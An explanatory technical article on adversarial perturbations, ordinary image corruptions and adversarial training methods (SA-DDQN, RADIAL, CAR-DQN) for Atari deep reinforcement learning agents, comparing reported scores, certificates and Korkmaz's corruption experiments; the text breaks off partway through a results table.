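# Adversarial training and robustness to ordinary image corruptions in deep reinforcement learning

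## What is the difference between an adversarial perturbation and an ordinary image corruption?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, making actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. Many of the resulting agents take images as input, and small changes to those images can ruin their performance. Adversarial training methods aim to make an agent withstand the most harmful small changes, which an attacker would compute against that particular agent. Images also change without an attacker, through lens blur, video compression and shifts in lighting. The direct evidence on whether adversarial training helps, hurts or makes no difference against these ordinary corruptions comes mainly from one researcher's experiments on Atari video games. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) concluded that adversarially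 trained agents are more fragile than those trained without adversarial methods.

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation from the agent's own network or a similar one, while ordinary corruptions such as blur or compression do not depend on which agent sees the image. The two can still look alike on a screen.

### An agent that plays from pixels

At each time step $t$, the game is in a *state* $s_t$, which is everything that determines what can happen next. The agent receives an *observation* (here an image), picks an *action* $a_t$, such as moving a paddle up, and gets a *reward* $r_t$, usually the points just scored. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later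 rewards count for less.

Many Atari agents get their policy from an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates this value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$.

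The DQN, introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), takes the last four frames of the game as input, each reduced from a 210×160 colour image to an 84×84 grey one. The network therefore receives 28,224 numbers, and it has one output per action. It needs several frames because a single Pong frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Papers on attacks mostly write $s$ for this stack of frames as well as for the state itself.

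When an image classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't affect which photograph it sees next, but an agent's action helps determine what it sees next. In one Pong example from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), a perturbation invisible to a human makes the agent choose the wrong move, so the paddle misses the ball and the agent loses the point. That changes the course of the game and therefore every frame the agent sees afterward.

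*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this. The attacker replaces the state $s$ that the agent observes with some $\nu(s)$, but the game continues from the true $s$ under the action the agent picked. The perturbation can therefore do harm only by changing the agent's actions. If the action stays the same, no points are lost, and even a wrong action may not matter when the ball is far away. This makes the number of changed actions a poor measure of lost points.

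### Perturbations computed against one agent

A "small" change needs a ruler, and researchers normally use an $\ell_p$ norm. For a change $\delta$ to an image with $n$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$, the $\ell_p$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. The $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $s$ is the set of all images $\hat s$ with $\|\hat s - s\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used these norms for their attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and conceded that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

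A *threat model* is the set of assumptions about what an attacker may change, which the ball defines, and what the attacker knows. An attacker is white-box if it has the network's weights and black-box otherwise. In SA-DDQN, their adversarial training method, Zhang and colleagues allowed an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255 for Atari agents, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is one grey level.

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

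$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how badly the network performs on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. For other norms, the fast gradient method moves along the gradient itself, scaled to the maximum length the attacker is allowed. An agent has no correct label to serve as $y$, so Huang and colleagues used the action the agent already preferred. A DQN picks the action with the largest $Q$-value, and the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere, so they used a softmax to turn the $Q$-values into probabilities for the attack only.

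Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear unit, which computes $w^\top x$ for a weight vector $w$, to explain why changing each pixel by one grey level can matter. If an attacker moves each of the $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a DQN's 28,224 inputs and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, or one grey level, that is about $111m$. If each pixel instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel. The typical change in the output is then $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about $0.66m$, if all weights have equal size. Choosing the signs therefore makes the effect 168 times as large. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply.

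Projected gradient descent repeats the fast gradient step with a smaller stride $\alpha$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B}\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{k},y))\big).$$

The operator $\Pi_B$ moves the image back to the nearest point of the allowed ball $B$ whenever a step leaves it.

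Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that flips the decision:

$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The function $f$ is at most zero exactly when the network gives the answer the attacker wants, and a search finds the smallest constant $c$ for which the attack works. In Korkmaz's version for agents, the attacker looks for the nearest $\hat s$ within a ball around $s$ for which $\arg\max_a Q(\hat s,a) \ne \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. This attack finds the size of the perturbation, so the size can differ from frame to frame.

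Huang and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to test adversarial examples on trained agents. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms, keeping up to three of the best agents for each combination. In many cases a fast gradient attack with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the score by half or more. The attacks tended to do the most damage to DQN agents. Perturbations computed on a different agent, even one trained with a different algorithm, did less damage, but often still a lot. This result has limited relevance to real cameras because a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, which disappears when the image is converted back to 8-bit form. The attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's own software.

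### Changes that ignore the agent

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test of robustness to ordinary image corruptions. Their common corruptions are changes that occur often in natural images and do not depend on the classifier. The benchmark has 15 types, each at five levels of severity, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression). They put small shifts, rotations and tilts in a separate benchmark of "perturbations". These do not depend on the network either, so "common corruption" includes them here.

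Snow and fog make little sense in Pong. Korkmaz used six operations on game frames, writing $s(i,j)$ for the pixel at position $(i,j)$:

- **Brightness and contrast:** $\hat s(i,j) = \alpha\, s(i,j) + \beta$. For the game BankHeist, $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 40$, so a pixel at grey level 100 goes to 160.
- **Median blur:** each pixel takes the median value of the $k \times k$ square around it, with $k$ of 3 or 5.
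- **Compression artefacts:** the discrete cosine transform rewrites the image as a sum of cosine waves. Compression throws away the fine, high-frequency waves, and the rebuilt image shows ringing near edges and visible blocks.
- **Rotation:** the frame turns around its centre, by 3 degrees in Pong and 1.4 in BankHeist.
- **Shift:** $\hat s(i,j) = s(i - t_i,\, j - t_j)$, with offsets of one or two pixels.
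- **Perspective change:** a 3×3 matrix $\Gamma$ sends each position to the one from which it takes its grey value,

$$\hat s(i,j) = s\!\left(\frac{\Gamma_{11} i+\Gamma_{12} j+\Gamma_{13}}{\Gamma_{31} i+\Gamma_{32} j+\Gamma_{33}},\ \frac{\Gamma_{21} i+\Gamma_{22} j+\Gamma_{23}}{\Gamma_{31} i+\Gamma_{32} j+\Gamma_{33}}\right).$$

Its size is the furthest distance that any corner of the frame moves, between 1 and 3 in these tests.

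These corruptions differ in how much information they destroy. A mild brightness change keeps all the information in the frame as long as no pixel is clipped to black or white. A 3×3 median filter erases a bright object on a dark background unless the object fills at least five of the nine pixels in some window. If that object is the ball, no policy can recover it from that frame, so a low score under blur would be partly due to the lost information.

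### Two objectives

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average and robustness to attackers as a minimum. Carried over from classifiers to agents, with $B(s)$ for the allowed ball and $C$ for a distribution over corruptions $c$, the two quantities are

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \min_{\nu(s)\in B(s)} \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \ \text{ with } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)),$$

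$$\text{average case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \ \text{ with } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c(s_t)).$$

If an agent still scores well under the worst change in the ball $B(s)$, it scores at least that well under every corruption that stays in $B(s)$. The first formula doesn't include corruptions outside the ball, so a policy could be perfect on the worst case and useless one step outside without affecting the objective. A good average over corruptions also guarantees little about the worst case. For example, an agent that scores 21 in Pong under 99 of 100 equally likely corruptions and −21 under the other still averages 20.58.

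An attacker can also change which policy is best in a game. In a three-state toy example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward once an attacker can swap the observations, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some reward.

Ordinary corruptions can lie far outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Adding 10 grey levels to every pixel of a frame on the 0–255 scale is barely noticeable to a person, but the change has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 10/255 (assuming no pixel is already near white). This is ten times a radius of 1/255, so a guarantee at that radius does not cover it. Shifting the picture can produce an even larger change. If a white object on a black background moves by a single pixel, some pixels along its edge go from 0 to 255, which is a change of 255 times the radius.

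Korkmaz's tests do not quite compute the second formula, though. She used fixed settings that differ from game to game, for example a contrast factor of 2.4 with an offset of −275 in Riverraid and 0.9 with 20 in JamesBond. She seems to have chosen settings that hurt performance rather than sampled changes according to how often they occur in practice, so "average case" describes these results only loosely.

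### Measuring the damage, and measuring visibility

Scores in different Atari games are not comparable, so Korkmaz reports the *impact* of a change:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{min}}}.$$

An impact of 0 means the agent loses no score, and 1 means its score falls to the minimum. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so an agent that scores 21 on clean frames and −20.8 under the Carlini-Wagner attack has an impact of $(21+20.8)/42 \approx 0.995$. Impact is measured relative to each agent's own clean score, so it doesn't show how good the agent was to begin with. An agent that falls from 21 to 0 and one that falls from 9 to −6 both have an impact of 0.5, so anyone choosing between them would want the raw scores too.

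Whether a person would notice the change calls for another measure, and the $\ell_p$ norms are bad at it. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that blur is a large change to the eye and a small one in $\ell_2$. Their alternative, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), runs both images through a network trained on some other visual task and compares what happens inside:

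$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}) \big\|_2^2 .$$

For each layer $l$, of height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, $\hat y^{\,l}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_0$ are the normalised activations for the two images, and $w_l$ weights the channels. The weights are fitted to 484,000 human judgments, most of which were choices about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even without fitted weights, distances between network activations matched human judgments 67 to 69 percent of the time, averaged over six test sets. The $\ell_2$ distance matched them 63 percent of the time, and people agreed with one another 74 percent of the time.

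Korkmaz uses LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance between images, to argue that ordinary corruptions can be less visible than attacks. In Pong the Carlini-Wagner perturbation has a distance of 0.61 and median blur only 0.035, but in BankHeist the attack has the smaller distance, 0.066 compared with 0.167 for blur. It is also unclear what these distances mean for Atari, because the human judgments behind LPIPS concerned 64×64 patches of photographs and video, and a Pong frame is mostly flat background. Visibility matters a good deal to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it hardly matters when the corruption is ordinary, such as dirt on a robot's lens.

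## How do adversarial training methods for these agents work, and what do they guarantee?

Attacking an agent while it trains, the most obvious way to make it withstand attacks, worked badly on Atari games. Zhang and colleagues tested a DQN trained with attacks on half of the frames. In Pong, it scored 10.1 without an attack, compared with 21 for standard training, and the minimum of −21 under a ten-step projected gradient attack with a radius of 1/255. In BankHeist, it scored 1,126 without an attack and 9 with one. Part of the problem is probably that an agent's own actions determine which frames it learns from, so an attack early in training can keep it away from the states where it would have learned to score. The more successful methods mostly let the agent play from clean frames and change the loss function instead.

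### SA-DDQN: a penalty when the action could change

SA-DDQN, which Zhang and colleagues called SA-DQN, builds on the setting introduced earlier, in which an attacker changes what the agent observes but not the game itself. They call it a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of each state under the worst attacker satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

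where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the game moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Repeating this update converges to the agent's worst-case value, so measuring one given agent is possible in principle. Finding the best agent is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some games no policy is best in every state against its own worst attacker, because a policy can do better in one state only by doing worse in another.

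They therefore try to limit the damage. They prove that the worst attacker can lower the value of any state by at most

$$\alpha \, \max_{s} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how far the action probabilities move, on a scale from 0 to 1. A DQN always takes its top action, so its distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, although the return can never change by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore useful for a DQN only if no allowed perturbation changes the action in any state. If one does, the bound still motivates the penalty but guarantees nothing beyond the 200-times limit.

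The penalty itself is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*(s)} \big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a) - Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\ -c \Big\}.$$

For each frame $s$ in a training batch, it works as follows:

1. The network evaluates the clean frame, and $a^*(s)$ is the action with the highest value.
2. A search over $B(s)$ finds the perturbed frame on which some other action does best relative to $a^*(s)$.
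3. The difference between those two values is the penalty, with a floor at $-c$ for a small constant $c$.
4. Training adds the penalty to the temporal-difference loss, $\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a second copy of the network that supplies the targets.

Suppose that "up" leads "down" by 2 points on the clean frame, but an attacker can shrink the lead to 0.3. The difference is then −0.3, and with $c = 1$ training widens the lead until it is at least 1 on every allowed frame. Because $a^*(s)$ is the action the network currently rates highest, and only the temporal-difference loss uses rewards, the penalty makes bad choices robust as well as good ones.

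Step 2 is the hard one because no fast method finds the exact maximum for a deep network. Projected gradient descent finds a harmful frame but may miss the worst one, so training against the attacks it finds can leave the agent vulnerable to others. The alternative, a convex relaxation, makes the maximum easy to bound from above. The network's ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, make the problem non-convex, so the relaxation lets each unit's output take any value in a convex region that contains the true one. Training can then lower the upper bound, which the true maximum cannot exceed. In Freeway, the version with projected gradient descent scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 with one, while the version with the relaxation scored 30.0 both times.

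### RADIAL: keeping the ranges of action values apart

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use a cheaper upper bound called interval bound propagation. Instead of single numbers, it passes a range for each number through the network. If a layer computes $z = Wx + b$ and every input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\underline z_j = (Wx+b)_j - \varepsilon \sum_i |W_{ji}|, \qquad \overline z_j = (Wx+b)_j + \varepsilon \sum_i |W_{ji}|.$$

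In a simple example, an image has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and an attacker can change each by up to the radius, 0.1. The value of "up" is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the value of "down" is $2x_1 + x_2$. On the clean image, the value of up is 1.7 and can change by $0.1 \times (3+1) = 0.4$, so it ranges from 1.3 to 2.1. The value of down is 1.2 and can change by 0.3, so it ranges from 0.9 to 1.5. The ranges overlap between 1.3 and 1.5, so the bounds don't rule out an attack that makes down look better.

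No attacker can actually do this, because up minus down equals $x_1$, which stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The interval bounds are too loose to show this because they are computed separately for each output, which allows $x_1$ to be low for one and high for the other at the same time. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer. The bounds become useful mainly because they are part of the loss, so training finds weights that make them tight.

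RADIAL penalises the overlap. If $a$ is the action taken and $y$ any other action, the adversarial loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot \max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y,\varepsilon) - \underline Q(s,a,\varepsilon) + \tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big)\Big],$$

with $Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) = \max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$. In the example, $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.5 and the second factor is $1.5 - 1.3 + 0.25 = 0.45$, so the term is 0.225. The full loss is $\kappa \mathcal L_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{nom}}$ is the standard loss. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.8 for their Atari Q-learning agents.

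Multiplying by $Q_{\text{diff}}$ brings the penalty for an overlap between two equally good actions close to zero, which is sensible because switching between them doesn't lower the score. The required margin also scales with the difference between the actions' values. SA-DDQN uses the same margin everywhere, and Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this distorts its action values when the natural differences are smaller than the margin.

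RADIAL is sensitive to the size of its margin, though. In RoadRunner without an attack, the agent scored 44,495 with the factor of one half, 20,385 with a quarter, and 4,870 with three quarters. The three-quarters agent played very badly, but its score stayed at exactly 4,870 under attacks of up to 5/255.

### Fitting perturbed frames to the same target

SA-DDQN and RADIAL both add a second objective to the usual one. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two objectives need not conflict. Its consistency assumption is that the truly best action is the same for every image in the ball around a state. This is plausible at a radius of one grey level, since slightly darkening a Pong frame doesn't change the best paddle movement. It is least plausible where two actions are almost equally good, but choosing the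 wrong one there lowers the return only slightly.

Under this assumption, they prove that the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy against the worst attacker. This is compatible with the toy game of Zhang and colleagues, where an attacker could swap any state for any other and the assumption therefore fails. The proof uses a modified Bellman operator, the rule that turns one estimate of $Q$ into the next:

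$$(\mathcal T_{\text{car}} Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat s' \in B(s')} Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The operator models an attacker that replaces the next state $s'$ with $\hat s'$. The agent picks the action that looks best in $\hat s'$, but the operator values that action in the true state $s'$. If the attacker cannot change the agent's choice, the resulting target is the same as the ordinary one, so the optimal value function $Q^*$ satisfies both the ordinary Bellman equation and the operator's version. Repeated updates may not converge to $Q^*$, because the operator is not a contraction. Li and colleagues show convergence to a solution near $Q^*$ only for smooth environments.

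Li and colleagues argue that standard DQNs are fragile, even though the best policy is already robust, because of how training measures error. A network only approximates $Q^*$, and standard training keeps its average error small. They construct a game in which the average error can be arbitrarily small while almost every state still has a harmful image within $\varepsilon$. The error is like a set of thin spikes, narrow enough to hardly affect the average but so densely packed that almost every state has one nearby. Limiting the largest error over all states and actions rules out such spikes.

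Their agent, CAR-DQN, approximates this with the loss

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s_i',a') - Q_\theta(\hat s,a_i) \Big|.$$

The target is computed from clean frames, and the network's output must match it for every perturbed version of $s_i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1 and are larger for samples with larger errors.

Li and colleagues also trained agents to minimise the average error without perturbed frames. Under attack in Pong, these agents scored −21, while CAR-DQN scored 21. But CAR-DQN differs from them in two ways, since it uses perturbed frames and also focuses on the largest errors. In another test, they kept the perturbed frames but weighted all samples equally. Under attack, this agent still scored 20.7 in Pong and 36,760 in RoadRunner, where the weighted version scored 48,230. Most of the robustness therefore seems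 to come from fitting the perturbed frames, and a smaller part from focusing on the largest errors.

Later papers, including Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, call the method Optimal Robust Policy. Korkmaz also describes it as achieving certified robustness, but that is too strong for the trained agents. When Li and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner maximum, the agent scored 21 in Pong under attack, but they could not certify any of its actions. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the theory from Q-learning to policy-based methods, which learn action probabilities directly.

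### Attackers that plan ahead

A projected gradient attack on a DQN perturbs each frame separately to turn the agent away from its preferred action at that moment, without accounting for what happens afterwards. An attacker that plans ahead can do more harm. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a short-sighted attacker only keeps the agent from its best action, while the strongest attacker leads it step by step into a trap.

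Finding the strongest attacker for a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker sees the true state, its action is the image it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) uses this idea in a training method called ATLA, which alternates between training the attacker and training the agent. On a few continuous-control tasks, the learned attacker was much stronger than earlier attacks, and ATLA gave the best results at the time under strong attacks. The paper also reports that an agent with a memory of past observations can be more robust, presumably because a single misleading observation then matters less.

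This approach is hard to use on images because each of the attacker's actions would consist of 7,056 numbers for an 84×84 frame. PA-AD, the attack of Sun and colleagues, splits the job between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's action probabilities, of which an Atari agent has at most 18. The actor, which does not learn, then computes the image change that pushes them as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal attack always exists among those that push as far as the radius allows, so in principle the split does not rule out an optimal attack. They report that PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks in both Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and that training against it improved robustness in many tasks.

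*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that alternating training needs twice as many interactions with the environment, because the agent and the attacker each need their own. One way to avoid this is worst-case-aware training (WocaR), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022. WocaR trains a second action-value function to estimate the return under the worst attack, and mixes it with the ordinary one. It computes the worst case from bounds on the network, so it needs no extra interactions.

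Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra play in a different way. The attacker gains exactly what the agent loses, so they use the agent's value function, with its sign reversed, as the attacker's. They also replace the hard limit on the attacker with a penalty for straying from a reference distribution of perturbations. This lets them train from stored experience (off-policy), and they report that their agents are robust and use data efficiently.

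### Scores with and without an attack

All the Atari results use the same four games, with agents that take a single 84×84 grey frame as input instead of a stack of four. Each cell lists the clean score, then the score under a ten-step projected gradient attack with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21 / −21 | 33.9 / 0 | 1,325.5 / 29.5 | 43,390 / 0 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
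| DQN, half of frames attacked | 10.1 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9.4 | 22,944 / 14 | Zhang and colleagues |
| SA-DDQN (convex relaxation) | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,237.6 / 1,237.0 | 45,870 / 44,300 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| RADIAL | 21 / 21 | 33.2 / 33.4 | 1,349.5 / 1,349.5 | 44,495 / 44,445 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| CAR-DQN | 21 / 21 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 | 49,500 / 48,230 | Li and colleagues |

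The three methods with a modified loss clearly work against this attack. The small gaps between their averages may not be meaningful, because 20 or 50 episodes are little evidence of how much a retrained agent would differ.

An agent that scores well under one attack can score far worse on a stronger test. Oikarinen and colleagues propose a "greedy worst-case reward", which uses bounds on the network's outputs to list the actions an attacker might be able to cause, then makes the agent take the one it values least. On this measure, SA-DDQN's score in RoadRunner falls from 44,300 to 0, while RADIAL's is 45,770. An agent with standard training by A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities, scores a perfect 21 in Pong under the projected gradient attack but −21 on the worst-case measure. Because the bounds may be loose, the list may include actions that no attacker can cause. The true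 worst case therefore probably lies between the two scores.

In a continuous-control test, Zhang and colleagues applied their penalty to PPO, another policy-learning algorithm, and trained an agent to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. The agent scored 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under an older attack, but only 1,224 under the strongest attack they tried. A score under any one attack is only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case score.

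Robustness also depends on the perturbation radius. RADIAL and SA-DDQN were both trained with a radius of 1/255. In RoadRunner, at a radius of 3/255, RADIAL still scored 39,560 and SA-DDQN scored 20,170. At 5/255, RADIAL scored 23,820 and SA-DDQN scored 3,350.

In the Atari games, adversarial training causes a small loss in score on clean frames, and the loss seems to shrink with newer methods. SA-DDQN scores 12 percent below standard training in Freeway and 7 percent below in BankHeist. RADIAL loses 2 percent in Freeway, and CAR-DQN beats standard training in two games. But this comparison favours adversarial training somewhat. The RADIAL and CAR-DQN agents started from a standard agent with 6 million steps of training and trained for another 4.5 million, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. No gain is possible in Pong, where 21 is the maximum score.

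RADIAL lowered clean scores more when Oikarinen and colleagues used it to train PPO agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On the training levels, RADIAL agents scored 7 percent lower than standard agents in Fruitbot, 14 percent lower in CoinRun and 24 percent lower in Jumper. On the full range of levels, most of them new to the agents, the difference disappeared in Fruitbot and CoinRun and was 9 percent in Jumper. Perhaps the standard agents had partly memorised their training levels.

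Adversarial training can lower or raise an agent's clean score (its score without an attack), depending on the task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, standard PPO had a clean score of 5,566, compared with 4,724 for RADIAL and 4,175 for the SA version of PPO. Standard PPO stayed ahead under an attack with a radius of 0.075 and fell behind only at 0.15. On a simulated humanoid, however, Zhang and colleagues found that their penalty raised the clean score from 5,271 to 6,624.

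Whether robustness must reduce an agent's performance on unperturbed observations depends on whether the allowed perturbations can hide information the agent needs. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The wide bridge is safer in fog, but an agent that always prepares for fog will take the longer route on clear days too. The consistency assumption of Li and colleagues fails here because the agent cannot tell from the foggy image which step is safe. In an Atari game, perturbations of one grey level mostly cannot hide needed information, but larger ones could hide much more.

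### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a DQN is a proof about one state. Let $u_a(s)$ be an upper bound on how far action $a$ can get ahead of the preferred action $a^*$:

$$Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*) \le u_a(s) \quad \text{for all } \hat s \in B(s).$$

If $u_a(s) \le 0$ for every other action, no image in the ball can change the agent's action. The *action certification rate* is the share of actions during play for which this holds. With the convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues reached rates of 100 percent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner.

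If every action in an episode is certified, an attacker within the radius cannot alter the episode, so the score is guaranteed too. A rate below 100 percent does not guarantee the score. At 98 percent, about 20 of every 1,000 decisions remain uncertified, and one changed action can take the agent into states that the evaluation never visited, where no actions have been certified. Zhang and colleagues say that certifying the reward itself is impossible for most tasks. A low rate doesn't prove that the agent is weak, because loose bounds can fail to certify an action that no attacker can change. SA-DDQN, for example, scored 44,678 in RoadRunner under a fifty-step attack, although fewer than half of its actions were certified.

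A certified action is also not necessarily a good one. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a Freeway agent with an alternative form of the RADIAL loss, and all of its actions were certified. It scored 21.75 at every radius they tested, while a standard agent scores about 34 on clean frames.

The guarantee also does not extend past its radius. SA-DDQN had every action in Pong certified at 1/255 and still scored 21 under an attack at 3/255, but its score fell to −19.75 at 5/255. The guarantee is specific to the norm as well, and an $\ell_\infty$ certificate at 1/255 does not cover even the mild brightness change or the one-pixel shift described earlier.

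Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" for methods like theirs because the training provides no certificates for data the agent has not seen. They also warn that words like "certified" and "robustness" may sound more convincing to non-experts than they should. They leave defences against realistic changes in contrast and brightness to future work.

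## Do adversarially trained Atari agents do worse under blur, compression and brightness changes?

Korkmaz tested SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents under ordinary corruptions and concluded that they are more fragile than agents with standard training. Her results support this for moderate changes in brightness, though probably only for SA-DDQN. But under blur, SA-DDQN did better than standard training in both games she tried. Her table shows that all the agents failed under most other corruptions. So the claimed trade-off depends on one figure, which varies compression artefacts, brightness, rotation and contrast.

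### Standard agents under simple corruptions

The experiments use the Atari games BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. The standard agents learned by double Q-learning, a variant of the DQN in which one network picks the next action and another estimates its value. They also used prioritised replay, which draws stored experiences with large errors more often. Each result is the mean of 10 runs.

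Korkmaz first asked whether changes that ignore the agent can hurt it as much as changes computed against it. She calls a change $\xi$ a *high-sensitivity direction* for a policy $\pi$ if it is hard to see and costs the agent much of its return:

$$d\big(s,\, s+\xi(s,\pi)\big) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] < \delta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

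Here $d$ is the LPIPS distance, so $\varepsilon$ limits how visible the perturbation is rather than how much any pixel's value changes. The fraction $\delta$ sets how much of its return the agent may keep. An adversarial perturbation can depend on the policy $\pi$, but a *fixed* high-sensitivity direction has to meet both conditions for every policy in a given set without using any information about those policies.

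She used the six corruptions as candidate fixed directions and compared them with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Each cell below gives the impact on a standard agent, then the LPIPS distance from the clean frame.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.982 / 0.066 | 0.451 / 0.262 | 0.995 / 0.613 | 0.928 / 0.271 | 0.567 / 0.134 |
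| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 / 0.031 | 0.913 / 0.011 | 1.000 / 0.219 | 0.951 / 0.215 | 0.663 / 0.105 |
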